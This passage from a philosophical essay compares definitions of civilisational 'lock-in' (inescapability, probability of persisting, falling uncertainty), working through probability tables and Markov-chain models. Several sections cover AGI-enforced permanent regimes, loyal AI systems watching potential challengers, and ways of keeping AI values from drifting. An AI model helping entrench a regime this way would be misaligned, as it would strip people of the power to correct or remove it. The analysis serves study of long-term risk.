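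If "almost impossible" means very difficult, the definition still doesn't cover the dictator, because signing is easy. If it means very improbable, the definition covers him, along with the AGI, the loyal citizens and the man who never has the conversation. But then what matters is how likely a state is to last, not whether anyone could end it. Ord's readers may well have understood him this way. This reading would also explain why the desired dystopia counts as lock-in, since people leave it alone because they like it.

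The table shows how the seven test cases come out if we keep ability in the definition.

| Case | Plain definition | Counting only people outside power | Counting fixed motives as constraints |
|---|---|---|---|
| A regime nobody can overthrow | Locked in only if its rulers can't end it either | Locked in | Locked in if its rulers can't end it or can't bring themselves to |
| A ruler who could change course but won't | Not locked in | Locked in if nobody can remove the ruler | Locked in only if the ruler's motives are fixed |
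| Endless boom and bust | Locked in only if nobody can stop the cycle | Locked in if no outsider can stop it | Locked in if those who could stop it can't bring themselves to |
| The United States or China, once dominant | Not locked in if the winner can share power | Locked in if the loser can't recover | Locked in if the winner can't bring itself to share power |
| A pleasant, changing utopia | Not locked in | Locked in if everyone shares power | Not locked in |
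| A reflective, open-minded society | Not locked in | Locked in if everyone shares power | Not locked in |
| Human extinction | Locked in | Locked in | Locked in |

Extinction gets the right result in every column, but only because no humans are left, which makes it trivially true that none of them can escape. The result is also right only for the feature "humans exist". If another species rebuilt civilisation 100 million years later, as MacAskill thinks fairly likely, the absence of civilisation would end without anyone having escaped from it. So a state can be inescapable for everyone in it and still end.

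### What the definition gets right

Two countries might each have a 99% chance of keeping their present constitution for a thousand years. In the first, citizens could change it at any election, but they keep it because they have thought about it and like it. In the second, soldiers shoot anyone who proposes an amendment. A definition based only on how likely the constitution is to last would treat the two countries the same. Under the inescapability definition, only the second is locked in, and most people would say that only its citizens have lost something.

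Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman concede that their definition does not distinguish a rash decision to impose one person's current best guess from a thoughtful society that is unlikely to change its mind but remains open to doing so. Ord's definition easily distinguishes the two, because the thoughtful society still has other options.

The difference also affects how to respond to a bad state. If the people in charge could change it but won't, it may be worth trying to persuade them or to place an honest adviser near them. If nobody can change it, persuasion is useless, and all the effort has to go into preventing the state from arising. People who might later discover that their values were mistaken will also want to know whether they could still act on that discovery.

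People can lose their options without knowing it. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, describes a totalitarian takeover that powerful AI has made permanent, although only the dictators' inner circle knows this. Everyone else keeps organising a resistance and hoping it will succeed, perhaps for the rest of human history. They seem to have lost their way out when the dictators took over, even though they still believed they had one. Greaves calls the dictatorship "permanently locked in" without discussing whether the inner circle could still dismantle it. This is a natural way to talk, which suggests that when some people coerce others, we tend to consider only the victims' options.

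It is harder to say whether lost options matter in themselves. Greaves suggests that defining an existential catastrophe by lost potential is equivalent to defining it by lost expected value, once we understand "potential" in the best way, though she admits that her argument isn't watertight. If she is right, closing off options is catastrophic only to the extent that it makes the future worse in expectation. But this is a view about which events are catastrophes, so someone could accept it and still think that the citizens with soldiers at the door have a complaint that the contented voters lack, even if both countries are equally rich and equally likely to stay as they are.

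### Stable against everything except certain decisions

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman describe an intermediate case, in which an institution's values depend on some people's decisions while "allowing for no other route to be changed". The institution would then be stable against everything except those decisions.

This removes the need to decide whether the people in question "can" change the values in some deep sense. One only has to name a source of change and ask what happens if it stays quiet. If D is the group whose decisions count, the condition is roughly

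P(S lasts, given that D never decides to change it) ≈ 1.

The state ruled by the dictator who will never sign is stable against everything except his own decision. The reflective society is stable against everything except its own reflection, and the state Alexander's citizens live in is stable unless a large enough group refuses at once. Describing states this way shows who could still change them, which just calling them "locked in" does not.

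The notion is also useful for people who want some stability without freezing everything. The report suggests that it could be good for an institution to be stable against everything except a few sources of change that people endorse, such as democratic voting or moral reflection. A group that is very unsure what it wants might protect the conditions for deliberating and leave the result open. (Ord similarly suggests that we might lock in the minimisation of lock-in.) The report warns that building such an institution might require some of the same procedures as locking in more specific values, so its builders would have to avoid accidentally making it too rigid.

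Naming the source of change still takes care, because someone has to judge whether a decision really belongs to the people who make it. For example, if a government controls everything its citizens read, it can in practice control the voters' decision, and so change a constitution that only a popular vote can amend.

Even when that is clear, the condition covers only the futures in which D leaves things alone. Suppose only a council of nine can amend a world constitution, and it has a 1% chance of doing so each year. The chance that the constitution survives unamended for a thousand years is 0.99 to the power of 1,000, or about one in 23,000. If the council's chance of amending it is one in a million each year, the constitution has a 99.9% chance of lasting that long. Everyone outside the council is equally powerless in both cases, which differ only in how likely the council is to act.

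## Lock-in as a state that very probably persists

Under the persistence definition, whether a society is locked in depends only on how likely it is to stay as it is, not on who could change it. A dictator who could sign away his power but never will has therefore locked in his regime, while a dictator who has called free elections for next spring has not.

In his interview with Future Matters, Finnveden describes a property of the world as locked in if it will very probably hold for a very long time, which he calls "predictable stability". The interview was about a report in which Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman use the word differently. There they call such a feature "very stable" and define lock-in by a fall in uncertainty. A very stable feature would therefore not meet the report's definition of lock-in if no one had ever doubted how it would turn out.

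Karnofsky also defines lock-in as a lasting state, in which key features of society stay in place indefinitely. Value lock-in in MacAskill's 2022 book is a lasting state too, at least as the economist Robin Hanson reads it. In his Overcoming Bias post *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* (2022), Hanson takes the term to mean a point after which the values that control actions stop changing.

One formula covers all of these versions. Let X(s) be the state of society at time s, and let A be a set of states that we agree to treat as the same, such as all those in which one party rules the world. Society is locked in to A at time t if

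P(X(s) is in A for every s from t to t + T) ≥ 1 − ε,

where T is a long time and ε is a small number. If T is a million years and ε is 0.1, the party must have at least a 90% chance of ruling without a break for a million years. Finnveden has in mind the probability that a highly informed observer would give, because people can be wrong about whether something is locked in.

Greaves and MacAskill use a slightly different test. They define a persistent state as a set of states in which the world, once there, will stay for an extremely long *expected* time. A regime with a 99% chance of collapsing within a year and a 1% chance of lasting a trillion years would pass this test, because its expected duration is ten billion years. This doesn't weaken their argument, which is about expected value, but few people would call such a regime locked in.

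### Absorbing states, nearly absorbing sets and attractors

The simplest mathematical model of a lasting state is an absorbing state, like the barriers in Arthur's model. Human extinction is about the closest real example, since the chance that humans would evolve again is tiny.

Most candidates for lock-in are better modelled as nearly absorbing sets. The process moves around inside the set but rarely leaves it. For example, a regime may change its ministers, laws and capital city while the same party stays in charge. Greaves and MacAskill think humanity's survival is also persistent in this sense, because its expected duration is vast despite the risks.

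An attractor is a set of states that a system moves towards from nearby and returns to after a small disturbance. A marble at the bottom of a bowl is in an attractor, while a marble on a level table isn't, though it may stay put for years if nobody touches it. An earlier draft of Greaves and MacAskill's paper used the term "attractor states" where the 2021 version has "persistent states". The newer term fits their argument better, since they only need the state to last. But an attractor gives us a reason to expect the state to last, because something restores it after a small disturbance. In a society, that might be a loyal police force or a backup copy of the constitution.

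If society has some fixed chance each century of entering a state it will never leave, it will eventually enter one. A chance of 0.1% per century, for example, adds up to 63% after 100,000 years and 99.995% after a million. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman consider this a solid reason to expect that society will eventually stabilise some of its features. Karnofsky similarly argues that societies that oppose lock-in keep getting new chances to change their minds, whereas a few years under a society that favours it could be enough to bring it about.

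The argument is weaker if the states are only nearly absorbing. Suppose society has a 1 in 1,000 chance per century of entering a stable state and, once there, a 1 in 100,000 chance per century of leaving it. In the long run, society will spend about 99% of its time in that state, in spells averaging ten million years, but it will always leave eventually.

### How small the risk of ending has to be

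If a state has the same chance h of ending in each century, its chance of surviving n centuries is (1 − h)^n. A million years is 10,000 centuries, so a state has at least a 90% chance of lasting that long only if h is no more than about 1 in 95,000.

| Chance of ending per century | Chance of lasting 1,000 years | Chance of lasting a million years | Chance of lasting a billion years |
|---|---|---|---|
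| 1 in 100 | 90% | practically nil | practically nil |
| 1 in 10,000 | 99.9% | 37% | practically nil |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.99% | 90% | practically nil |
| 1 in 100 million | almost 100% | 99.99% | 90% |

A state with a 1% chance of ending each century has about a 2 in 10^44 chance of lasting a million years. These rates have to cover every way the state could end. If a regime faces ten independent, equally likely threats, each must have less than about a one in a million chance per century of ending it for the regime to very probably last that long.

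Nobody could establish from the historical record that a state's chance of ending each century is low enough for it to very probably last a million years. A state with a 1% chance of ending each century still has an 82% chance of lasting two thousand years, so surviving that long is only weak evidence that the true rate is 1 in 100,000 rather than 1%. Anyone who claims that a society would last a million years has to argue from how the society works and what could bring it down.

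### Lock-in escape velocity

A regime can be locked in even if its risk of ending is not tiny at the start, as long as it can keep lowering that risk. MacAskill calls this "lock-in escape velocity". He imagines a world government whose leaders will very probably stay in power for 10 years. During that time they make it very likely that they will stay for another 20, then they use those 20 years to secure the next 40, and so on.

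He doesn't say how likely each stage is to fail, and the government's chance of lasting depends heavily on this. After n stages the government has lasted 10 × (2^n − 1) years, so it passes a million years in the seventeenth stage. If each stage has a 5% chance of failing, the government completes all seventeen with probability 0.95^17, or about 42%. It has about a 25% chance of passing a billion years and a 15% chance of passing a trillion. These chances are high for a government that began with a 5% chance of losing power in its first decade, but its chance of lasting for ever is still zero.

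If the chance of failure halves each time, from 5% to 2.5% to 1.25% and so on, the chance of lasting for ever is about 90%.

In general, let p₁, p₂, p₃ and so on be the chances of failing at each stage, given that the regime has survived the earlier ones. The chance of surviving every stage is

(1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)(1 − p₃)…

As long as no single failure is certain, this product is above zero exactly when the sum p₁ + p₂ + p₃ + … is finite. It isn't enough for the chances of failure to shrink towards zero. If they are 5%, half of 5%, a third of 5% and so on, their sum grows without limit and the regime is certain to fall eventually, though it has an 84% chance of lasting a million years first. If they shrink with the square of the stage number (5%, a quarter of 5%, a ninth of 5% and so on), the regime has a 92% chance of lasting for ever.

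A government can last for ever even if its early stages are quite shaky. If its chance of losing power is 50% in the first decade, 25% in the next stage, 12.5% in the one after, and keeps halving, it has a 29% chance of lasting for ever. The assumption to defend is therefore that the risk keeps falling this fast.

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman give some reasons to expect it to fall. A dominant group would not have to achieve all its stability at once, start with all the technology it needed, or decide immediately what to preserve. They also think that AGI could speed up political and technological change so much that human leaders would need an unusually stable society just to stay safe for the rest of their own lives. Once the leaders had achieved that, for instance by setting up central enforcement of international agreements, making the society a few orders of magnitude more stable might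 take little extra effort. But they allow that other factors could make each further improvement harder.

Escape velocity makes it hard to say when lock-in happens. On its first day, the government in the example where a 5% risk keeps halving has a 90% chance of lasting forever, though it only has the means to hold power for a decade. Anyone who sets the threshold for lock-in at 90% should say it is already locked in. MacAskill similarly thinks the point of no return could come well before anyone has the technology for permanent control, and that it may be possible to reach escape velocity today. He suggests the American Founding Fathers might turn out to have reached it, if the United States wins the race to superintelligence and builds their liberal values into institutions that AGI enforces.

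The same process could be benign. In his post *Bootstrapping to viatopia*, MacAskill describes a leading country that pauses its most advanced AI development for a month to think, then decides that it needs another month. ("Viatopia" is his word for a society on track to a near-best outcome.) One commenter pointed out that leaders who want to keep power have a steady motive to extend their rule, whereas people who pause to reflect may change their minds about whether to keep reflecting. It is therefore less clear why their pauses should get longer.

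### Why anyone thinks such low rates are possible

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that with AGI, an institution could pursue almost any set of values for millions, perhaps trillions, of years. It would have to preserve a record of those values, stay faithful to them, and survive any threats from the rest of the world.

The record is the easiest part to preserve. Suppose each copy of a constitution has a 1 in 1,000 chance of becoming corrupted each year, independently of the others, and a caretaker then restores every copy to match the majority. With three copies, the chance that most are corrupted in the same year is about 3 in a million. With eleven, it is about 1 in 2 quadrillion. Adding copies raises the cost slowly but reduces the chance of error exponentially. Computers can protect calculations similarly, by running each step on several machines and passing on the most common answer.

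This depends on the errors being independent. If each year also brings a one-in-a-million chance of a disaster that destroys all the copies at once, the constitution has only a 37% chance of surviving for a million years, no matter how many copies there are. Spreading the copies around the world, and eventually through space, would mean that only a global catastrophe or a deliberate attack could destroy them all.

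Staying faithful is harder, because an AI system can process information without error and still change its values. It has to learn about the world to be useful, and learning might shift those values. As with MacAskill's constitution, the institution could reload the original system for each important decision and give it only the information it needs. It could also present the arguments to several copies in different orders, to check that the order didn't determine their answer. Systems that had learned less could supervise those that had learned more. The authors know of no convincing objection to complete stability, but admit that they can't identify and rule out every source of drift.

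"AGI and Lock-in" assumes an institution that already dominates the rest of the world militarily and economically. Such an institution could run enough loyal AI systems to watch anyone who might threaten it. The paper also cites Ord's estimate that natural disasters have about a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing an existential catastrophe this century. An institution that faced this risk every century would have only a 37% chance of lasting a million years, so it would have to be better than present-day humanity at surviving such disasters. The paper argues that it would be, because asteroids and supervolcanoes threaten the whole world mainly by filling the sky with dust, and AI systems could keep running through a few dark years on nuclear power or stored energy.

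The paper's most confident claim is about stability for millions of years on Earth, because a civilisation could achieve that by giving up growth and new technology altogether. Leaving aliens aside, it puts the chance that a society could be stable for a trillion years at more than half. These claims are about what people could build if most of the world's powers agreed to it, and the paper says much less about whether anybody will.

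### Competition, aliens and slow decay

Hanson doubts that AI would make values stable just because it doesn't die. Firms, cities and nations are roughly immortal too, and their values change a lot. Software can be copied forever, but it "consistently rots". Even immortal beings with stable values could form many competing powers, so lock-in would also require someone to take over. Hanson thinks MacAskill's book offers only one scenario for such a takeover, in which a single AI very quickly outgrows everybody else, and he considers it unlikely.

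The first of these objections has a decent answer. Cities change because nobody resets them to their original values, and software changes because programmers adapt it to a changing world. An institution that could restore earlier versions of its staff and stop the world from changing would avoid much of this, though doing so would cause terrible harm. The objection about competition is stronger, because the feasibility argument assumes dominance. But competition might end without a single winner. Karnofsky suggests that the great powers could divide the galaxy by treaty, or that settlements in space could prove much easier to defend than to attack. Several different regimes might then each become permanent.

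Hanson describes a second route to lasting values, in which nobody takes over and competition gradually makes the fittest values the most common. This would also be lock-in under the persistence definition, once the process had finished. He worries that a central power strong enough to prevent this outcome would bring about the other kind of lock-in sooner.

Aliens are another risk to lock-in. Hanson expects them to arrive in roughly a billion years. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman agree that first contact is probably billions of years away, so it hardly affects a claim about the next few million years. It matters more for claims about eternity, though perhaps only temporarily. In about 150 billion years, the expansion of space should make it impossible to travel beyond a few dozen nearby galaxies. If one institution controlled such a group of galaxies by then, no outsider could ever reach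 it, and the risk from aliens would fall to zero.

### Tarsney's rate of nullifying events

In *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, Tarsney asks whether longtermism could survive if none of this works and the risk never falls. He compares spending a million dollars on public health, which would buy about 10,000 years of healthy life, with spending it on preventing existential catastrophe, which would make the world very slightly more likely to contain an intelligent civilisation a thousand years from now.

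This second benefit lasts until what he calls an exogenous nullifying event, after which it no longer matters whether civilisation survived those thousand years. One example is a later catastrophe that destroys civilisation. Another is the arrival of aliens who would have settled Earth if it were empty, since there would then have been a civilisation here either way. If such events happen at a constant rate r, the chance that none has happened by time t is e^(−rt).

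If humanity stays on Earth, the expected value of the money spent on preventing catastrophe is

p × v × (the integral of e^(−rt) from the year 3022 to the end of life on Earth),

where p is the amount by which the money raises the chance of survival and v is the value of civilisation per year. On Tarsney's deliberately cautious numbers, this beats public health only if r is below about 0.000000012 per year, or roughly one in a million per century. If humanity spreads through space, the number of settled stars grows with the cube of time, and r only has to be below about 0.000135 per year, or 1.3% per century.

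At that higher rate, a nullifying event comes after about 7,400 years on average, and there is practically no chance of going a million years without one. So an effect can be worth pursuing on longtermist grounds even if it falls far short of lock-in by a million-year standard.

Tarsney also points out that an effect lasts only if the *alternative* would have lasted too. Imagine a tyranny that has a 1 in 100,000 chance of ending each century, and a free society that has a 1% chance of turning into that same tyranny each century. The tyranny counts as locked in under the million-year standard, but preventing it today would mostly postpone it. The benefit of starting out free shrinks by about 1% per century, so 37% of it remains after 10,000 years and almost nothing after 100,000.

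Tarsney chose a constant rate partly because it is unfavourable to longtermism. He notes that people a hundred years ago could hardly have imagined most of the existential risks that worry us today, so new risks may appear even after humanity has spread to other stars, when many people expect the danger to fall. A regime trying to reach escape velocity could likewise halve every known threat at each stage and still meet new ones. Under the feasibility argument, it could prevent this by forbidding research or by reaching the point where nothing important was left to invent, but it would have to survive until then.

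Uncertainty about a state's risk of ending makes long survival more likely than a single middling estimate of that risk would suggest. Suppose someone thinks the risk per century is equally likely to be 1% or 1 in 100 million. They should give the state about a 50% chance of lasting a million years, because it almost certainly will if the lower rate is correct. If it has already survived for 100,000 years, they can be nearly certain that the lower rate is correct. Their estimate of the risk therefore falls as the state survives, even though the true rate never changes.

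### How long is long enough?

Lock-in cannot literally last for ever, because usable energy will eventually run out. Riedel wrote of fixing goals permanently, and Karnofsky of plausibly billions of years. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman accept a shorter duration, and speak of global value lock-in if it lasts at least millions of years and substantially affects how valuable the long-run future is.

The second half of that condition matters because a million years may be a large part of the future or a tiny one. A regime that lasts a million years fills half of civilisation's history if civilisation dies out after two million years, but if civilisation lasts a trillion years, the regime's share is equivalent to about 42 minutes of an eighty-year life. The regime could still matter enormously by shaping what came afterwards, but its importance would then come from those effects rather than from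 its own persistence.

The choice of T also affects the test cases. Extinction locks in the absence of humans on any standard. If another species would take a hundred million years to rebuild civilisation, the absence of *civilisation* on Earth is locked in for a million years but not for a billion. The regime that nobody can overthrow is locked in only if it is also unlikely to fall apart or give up power. The society that has thought everything through is also locked in if it has already heard every argument that might have changed its mind, even if it is open-minded.

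Even with T and ε fixed, we can't use the formula to decide whether the society that swings between boom and bust is locked in until we choose the set A. Society leaves A within decades if A contains only the booms, but may stay in it for a billion years if A also contains the busts.

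## When a changing society counts as the same state

Societies are always changing, so anyone who defines lock-in as persistence has to decide how much a society can change and still count as being in the same state. MacAskill thinks the definition can go wrong by allowing too much change or too little.

If the grain is too coarse, the definition counts some societies as locked in that don't seem to be. His example is "common-sense utopia", which is roughly what people describe when asked to imagine an ideal society. It is like ours, but without the most glaring flaws and with plenty of the things people currently want. Suppose such a society lasts for thousands of years, and its citizens start new religions, rewrite the constitution several times and move to other planets. On a coarse enough grain, it has stayed in one state the whole time, so it counts as locked in, although nothing seems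 to be holding it in place.

If the definition divides states too finely, it leaves out societies that do seem locked in. For example, a society that can only alternate between booms and busts never stays in either for long. If booms and busts count as different states, it has no lasting state, but its citizens could reasonably complain that they were stuck in the cycle.

Both problems come from a simple fact about probability. If a set of states B contains everything in a smaller set A, then a society that stays in A also stays in B, so

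P(society stays in B) ≥ P(society stays in A).

Describing a state more broadly can therefore never lower the probability that it persists. This lets people argue that a society is locked in by broadening the description until the probability passes their threshold, or argue that it isn't by adding detail.

The utopia is a weaker counterexample than it looks, though. Under the persistence definition, a society is locked in only if it was very likely to last, and a free society that stays pleasant for 5,000 years may just have been lucky. If each generation of 25 years had a 1% chance of ruining it, it had only a 13% chance of lasting that long, so it was never locked in, even on the coarse grain. MacAskill needs a utopia that was very likely to stay pleasant whatever its citizens did with their freedom. But then it sounds less odd to say that its pleasantness was locked in.

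### A small model of boom and bust

Suppose that in any decade a society is either open, in a boom or in a bust. While it is open, it can still move to any of the three conditions. These are its chances of being in each condition a decade later:

| Now | Open | Boom | Bust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open | 98% | 1% | 1% |
| Boom | 0% | 80% | 20% |
| Bust | 0% | 20% | 80% |

Booms and busts each last 50 years on average, and a boom has about a 2 in 10 billion chance of lasting a thousand years. But the society will always be in one of these two states, because each can only be followed by the other. Mathematicians call a set of states closed if the process can never leave it.

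The open society has a 13% chance of still being open after a thousand years. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Notes on finite-state Markov chains* (2005) gives the standard result that a process with finitely many states eventually enters, with probability one, the states it is certain to keep returning to. In this model those states are boom and bust, so the open society is bound to end up in the cycle between them.

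Knowing that the society is in a boom today helps to predict the next few decades, but not the next few centuries. The chance that it is in a boom n decades from now is

1/2 + 1/2 × 0.6^n,

which is 80% after ten years, 54% after fifty and 50.3% after a hundred. Beyond that, guessing the phase is a coin toss. Other features of the same society are much easier to predict:

| Question about a society in the cycle | Answer |
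|---|---|
| Will it ever be open again? | No |
| Will it be in a boom a million years from now? | 50% chance |
| What share of the next 10,000 years will it spend in booms? | Very probably 44% to 56% |
| What share of the next million years will it spend in booms? | Very probably 49.4% to 50.6% |

So whether this society is locked in depends on which feature we consider. Its loss of openness and the share of time it spends in booms are locked in, but its phase at any distant date is not.

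People can also care about the share of time a society spends in booms without being able to predict which phase it will be in. If somebody cut the chance that a boom ends in a given decade from 20% to 10%, the society would spend two thirds of its time in booms instead of half. That could be an enormous benefit, even though nobody could name a distant decade that it would improve.

The phase is unpredictable only because the switching is random. If booms and busts each lasted exactly fifty years, anyone who knew when the cycle began could work out the phase for any later year, and the starting date would determine which distant generations lived through busts.

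In a footnote, MacAskill suggests modelling lock-in as an absorbing state if time moves in steps, or as an attracting fixed point if time is continuous. A system at a fixed point does not change, so this model leaves out his own example of boom and bust. A better model for that case is a limit cycle, a closed loop that nearby paths approach and then follow repeatedly.

Small random shocks affect a limit cycle much as they affect the society in the table. Giacomin, Poquet and Shapira (2015), in *Small noise and long time phase diffusion in stochastic limit cycle oscillators*, proved that under shocks of size ε, the path stays close to the loop for times up to about e^(c/ε²), where c is a positive constant. Its position on the loop starts to wander randomly much sooner, after a time of about 1/ε². If ε is 0.1 and c is 1, the position becomes unpredictable after about 100 units of time, while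 the path stays close to the loop for more than 10^43 units.

### Would a real cycle last?

Some real systems seem to persist because they fluctuate. *Resilience and Stability of Ecological Systems* (Holling, 1973) describes the spruce budworm, an insect in the forests of eastern Canada. It is usually very rare, but it had broken out six times since the early 1700s. An outbreak needs plenty of mature fir trees and a run of unusually dry years. The budworms then multiply faster than their predators can eat them. They kill most of the mature fir, and then their numbers collapse. Between outbreaks, fir crowds out spruce and birch, so without the budworm the forest would lose its spruce and birch.

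Holling distinguishes a system's stability, or how well it returns to equilibrium after a disturbance, from its resilience, or how well it absorbs disturbances while the relationships within it stay the same. He thinks the forest is so resilient because it is highly unstable. If states were defined finely, each outbreak would count as the end of one, even though the outbreaks help to keep the forest going. A society could work similarly if, say, every economic crash bankrupted anyone rich enough to challenge its rulers.

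It is less clear that a whole civilisation could stay in such a cycle. In *The Future of Humanity* (2009), Bostrom considers a future in which civilisation keeps collapsing and recovering. No advanced civilisation could have a realistic chance of overcoming the cause of the collapses, or one would eventually break the pattern. But the cause couldn't be so destructive that it killed everyone. Bostrom concludes that the cycle would need a "carefully calibrated homeostatic mechanism", and that even if it lasted many millennia, one might expect it to end, perhaps in extinction or in a civilisation that no longer collapses.

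In that case boom and bust are only nearly closed. Suppose a full cycle takes about a century, and each one has a 2% chance of being the last. The pattern has a 13% chance of lasting 10,000 years and almost no chance of lasting a million.

A long record of ups and downs within the same limits doesn't show that the limits will hold. Holling reports that the yearly catch of lake trout in Lake Michigan fluctuated around six million pounds from 1898 to 1940. The catch then rose for four years, before the trout collapsed almost to extinction by the 1950s. Fishing had long been making the population more fragile without any obvious sign, and the arrival of a parasite, the sea lamprey, was then enough to make it collapse.

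### Regions, error bounds and features that matter

MacAskill's footnote also mentions that letting a society persist in a *region* of possible states easily includes the cycle. The society in the model then counts as locked in to the region {boom, bust}.

This fixes definitions that are too restrictive but not those that are too permissive, since the utopia stays in the region of pleasant societies. It also ignores the order of events. One society might always go from boom to crash to slump to recovery, while another moves among those four conditions at random. Both stay in the same region, but only the first follows what MacAskill calls a "narrow range of trajectories".

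Formation Research, an organisation that studies the risks of lock-in, has tried to make persistence measurable. It counts a feature as locked in if the feature stays constant, within error bounds, from one time until a much later one. The bounds cover every situation in which we would describe the feature as fundamentally the same, and researchers are supposed to set them case by case. For example, the organisation treats the Great Wall of China as stable over 2,600 years even if 0.1% of the wall's parts have moved.

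How long the wall has lasted depends on how we describe it. Most of the brick wall that tourists visit dates from the Ming dynasty, which began in 1368, and earlier walls often followed other routes. "There is a long defensive wall in northern China" may have been true for 2,600 years, but "this wall is standing" has been true for only a few centuries. "The wall guards China's northern frontier" stopped being true in the seventeenth century, when the Qing dynasty came to rule the land on both sides. Physical measurements of the wall can't settle which of these features we should ask about.

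Error bounds also work badly for cycles. Suppose income per person is 100 in a boom and 40 in a bust. Bounds of 0.1% would exclude the cycle, while bounds wide enough to include it would also include a free society whose income wandered anywhere between 40 and 100. The definition also counts features that survived by luck, because it depends on whether a feature *stays* constant, not on how likely it was to.

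Another repair is to consider only features that matter. Formation Research accepts that its definition covers features it isn't particularly interested in, such as the Earth's temperature or the concept of work, and it concentrates on aspects of culture such as values, power and scientific progress. MacAskill likewise cares more about whether values persist than about whether a particular person or regime does. The distinction is important because institutions can survive after their values change, as Hanson pointed out in his Overcoming Bias post.

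This restriction excludes the Great Wall, but we still have to choose how finely to describe each remaining feature. MacAskill counts any "recipe" for how a society's values should change as part of those values. A society that always follows the best argument might change its opinions every century but never change its recipe. Its values are locked in if they are its way of forming opinions, but not if they are the opinions themselves. The restriction also fails to exclude the utopia, since few features matter more than whether people's lives are pleasant.

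### Gerrymandered and trivial features

We can gerrymander features, much as politicians draw an electoral district in a strange shape so that their party wins. Suppose a country is a monarchy until 2100, a republic until 2500 and a military dictatorship from then on. We can define a feature that a country has if it is a monarchy before 2100, a republic between 2100 and 2500, or a military dictatorship later. This country has that feature in every year of its history. The philosopher Nelson Goodman made a similar point in 1955 with the word "grue". A thing is grue if it is green and people examine it before a certain date, or if it is blue and they don't.

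With hindsight, people can describe any history so that some feature of it persists. The persistence definition gives some protection against this, because it requires the feature to have been very likely to last, and nobody in 2000 would have thought that exact sequence of governments likely. But people can also choose a contrived feature in advance. Suppose a country could adopt any of ten forms of government and has only a 5% chance of ever becoming a theocracy. Then the feature "governed in one of the other nine ways" has a 95% chance of lasting for the country's whole future, even if there is a revolution every decade.

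Facts about the past count as lasting states even more easily. If somebody has toast for breakfast, it will always be true that they had toast that day. Nobody can undo this fact, so it also meets the inescapability definition.

We could require a feature to describe society at one time, without mentioning any other time. This rules out the toast and the feature that switches in 2100 and 2500. (Goodman would object that whether a word seems to mention a date depends on the language one starts with, but people who worry about lock-in mostly start with the same language.) The requirement doesn't rule out the list of nine governments, which is a poor example of lock-in because it excludes so little.

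The importance of a lasting set of states therefore depends on how much it excludes as well as how long it lasts. *The Future of Humanity* explains that any closed system with finitely many possible states must eventually either stop in one of them or start repeating itself. Even a system with infinitely many states may have only finitely many that anyone could tell apart. A society will always stay within *some* set of states, so it is more informative to ask which states it could once have reached and now can't.

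### Is there a right grain?

Physicists face a similar choice when they describe a gas by its pressure and volume instead of the position of every molecule. Shalizi and Moore (2003), in *What Is a Macrostate?*, ask what makes one way of grouping the gas's possible conditions better than another. Persistence alone isn't enough, because one could put every possible condition into a single group and correctly predict that the gas will stay in it without learning anything about the gas.

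Shalizi and Moore start with the quantities observers can measure and care about. If these quantities don't predict their own future as well as possible, the observers should add distinctions until they do. Two histories belong to the same state if they give the same probabilities for everything that might happen next. Shalizi and Moore show that each choice of starting quantities has exactly one coarsest grouping that works.

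In the model of boom and bust, suppose we only want to know whether the society is open. A society in a boom or a bust will never be open again, so we should treat the two as one state. Because that state is absorbing, the cycle is a single lasting state for this question. Now suppose we want to know whether people are rich, which they are both in a boom and in an open society. A boom has a 20% chance of turning into a bust by the next decade and an open society has only a 1% chance, so we can't group those two conditions and need all three states.

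Once we have a question, this method gives us a principled way to choose the level of detail, but we still have to choose the question. *Optimal high-level descriptions of dynamical systems* (2014) goes further and sets out a way to choose a simplified description by its practical benefit, though somebody has to specify that benefit first. For the future of humanity, Bostrom proposes leaving out details such as what you will eat next Thursday and keeping the "important fundamental features of the human condition". That seems right, but people have to judge which features are important.

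I don't think this makes lock-in a matter of opinion. Two people who care about different features can disagree about whether a society is locked in without either being wrong, so they have to say which feature they mean. Once they agree on a feature, how likely it is to last depends on how the society works.

Grouping societies by how good they are has an awkward result for MacAskill's example. He thinks that common-sense utopia might be only slightly better than today's world when compared with the best futures we could achieve. If so, all the forms the utopia takes over thousands of years could fall within a narrow band near the bottom of the scale. A utopia very likely to stay in that band would be a worrying case of lock-in by his own standards, however free and varied it seemed to its citizens.

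Grouping by value also requires us to know what is valuable. MacAskill thinks we have almost no idea what the best futures would look like, so a grain based on today's values might hide the differences that turn out to matter most. For instance, someone who counted only human welfare would treat two societies as the same even if only one tortured animals or digital minds. It seems safer to check several grains, including some that matter only on moral views we doubt.

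### Uncertainty needs a grain too

Defining lock-in by a fall in uncertainty doesn't avoid these problems, because we still have to say what the uncertainty is about. Eating breakfast ends the uncertainty about whether you will have toast that morning, but it doesn't lock in the long-term future.

The choice of feature can even determine whether uncertainty falls or rises. Suppose we add a fourth condition to the model, lasting prosperity, which never ends once it begins, and an open society is equally likely to end up there or in the cycle of boom and bust. If the society then enters the cycle, the probability that it will spend the distant future there rises from 50% to 100%, so that question is settled. But the probability that people will be prosperous in a particular year a million years from now falls from 75% to 50%, so we are less certain about that.

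## Lock-in as a moment that settles the outcome

From the date the open society in that model enters the cycle of boom and bust, it is certain that the society will never be open again. The uncertainty-reduction definition is about such dates. In their Forethought report, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman call a feature of humanity's long-term future locked in at a particular time if there is "notable uncertainty" before that time about how the feature will turn out in the long run, and significantly less uncertainty afterward. In particular, far fewer possibilities must still have a non-trivial probability after that time.

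Suppose ten languages each have a 10% chance of being the world's official language in the distant future. Then a convention founds a world government. Afterwards English and Mandarin have a 49% chance each, and the other eight languages share the remaining 2%. The long-run official language is now locked in, although nobody knows which of the two it will be.

We can write the definition with a count. Let N(t) be the number of long-run outcomes that have a probability above some small δ, given everything that has happened up to time t. A feature is locked in at t if

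N is large just before t and much smaller just after t.

If δ is 1%, the convention cuts N from ten to two. The probabilities are those a very well informed observer would assign, as in Finnveden's account of stability.

The feature has to be at least somewhat important, so what someone ate for breakfast doesn't count. Only the long run matters, so the new government could work in French for its first two centuries without changing whether the outcome is locked in. A dictator who could free everyone but never will is not a counterexample, because the definition depends on how likely he is to free them, regardless of whether he can.

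### Extinction and the settlement of space

Human extinction, one of the report's two examples, would end the uncertainty about whether any people will be alive in ten million years. But if a plague left a few hundred survivors, none of whom could have children, the outcome would be settled perhaps sixty years before the last of them died.

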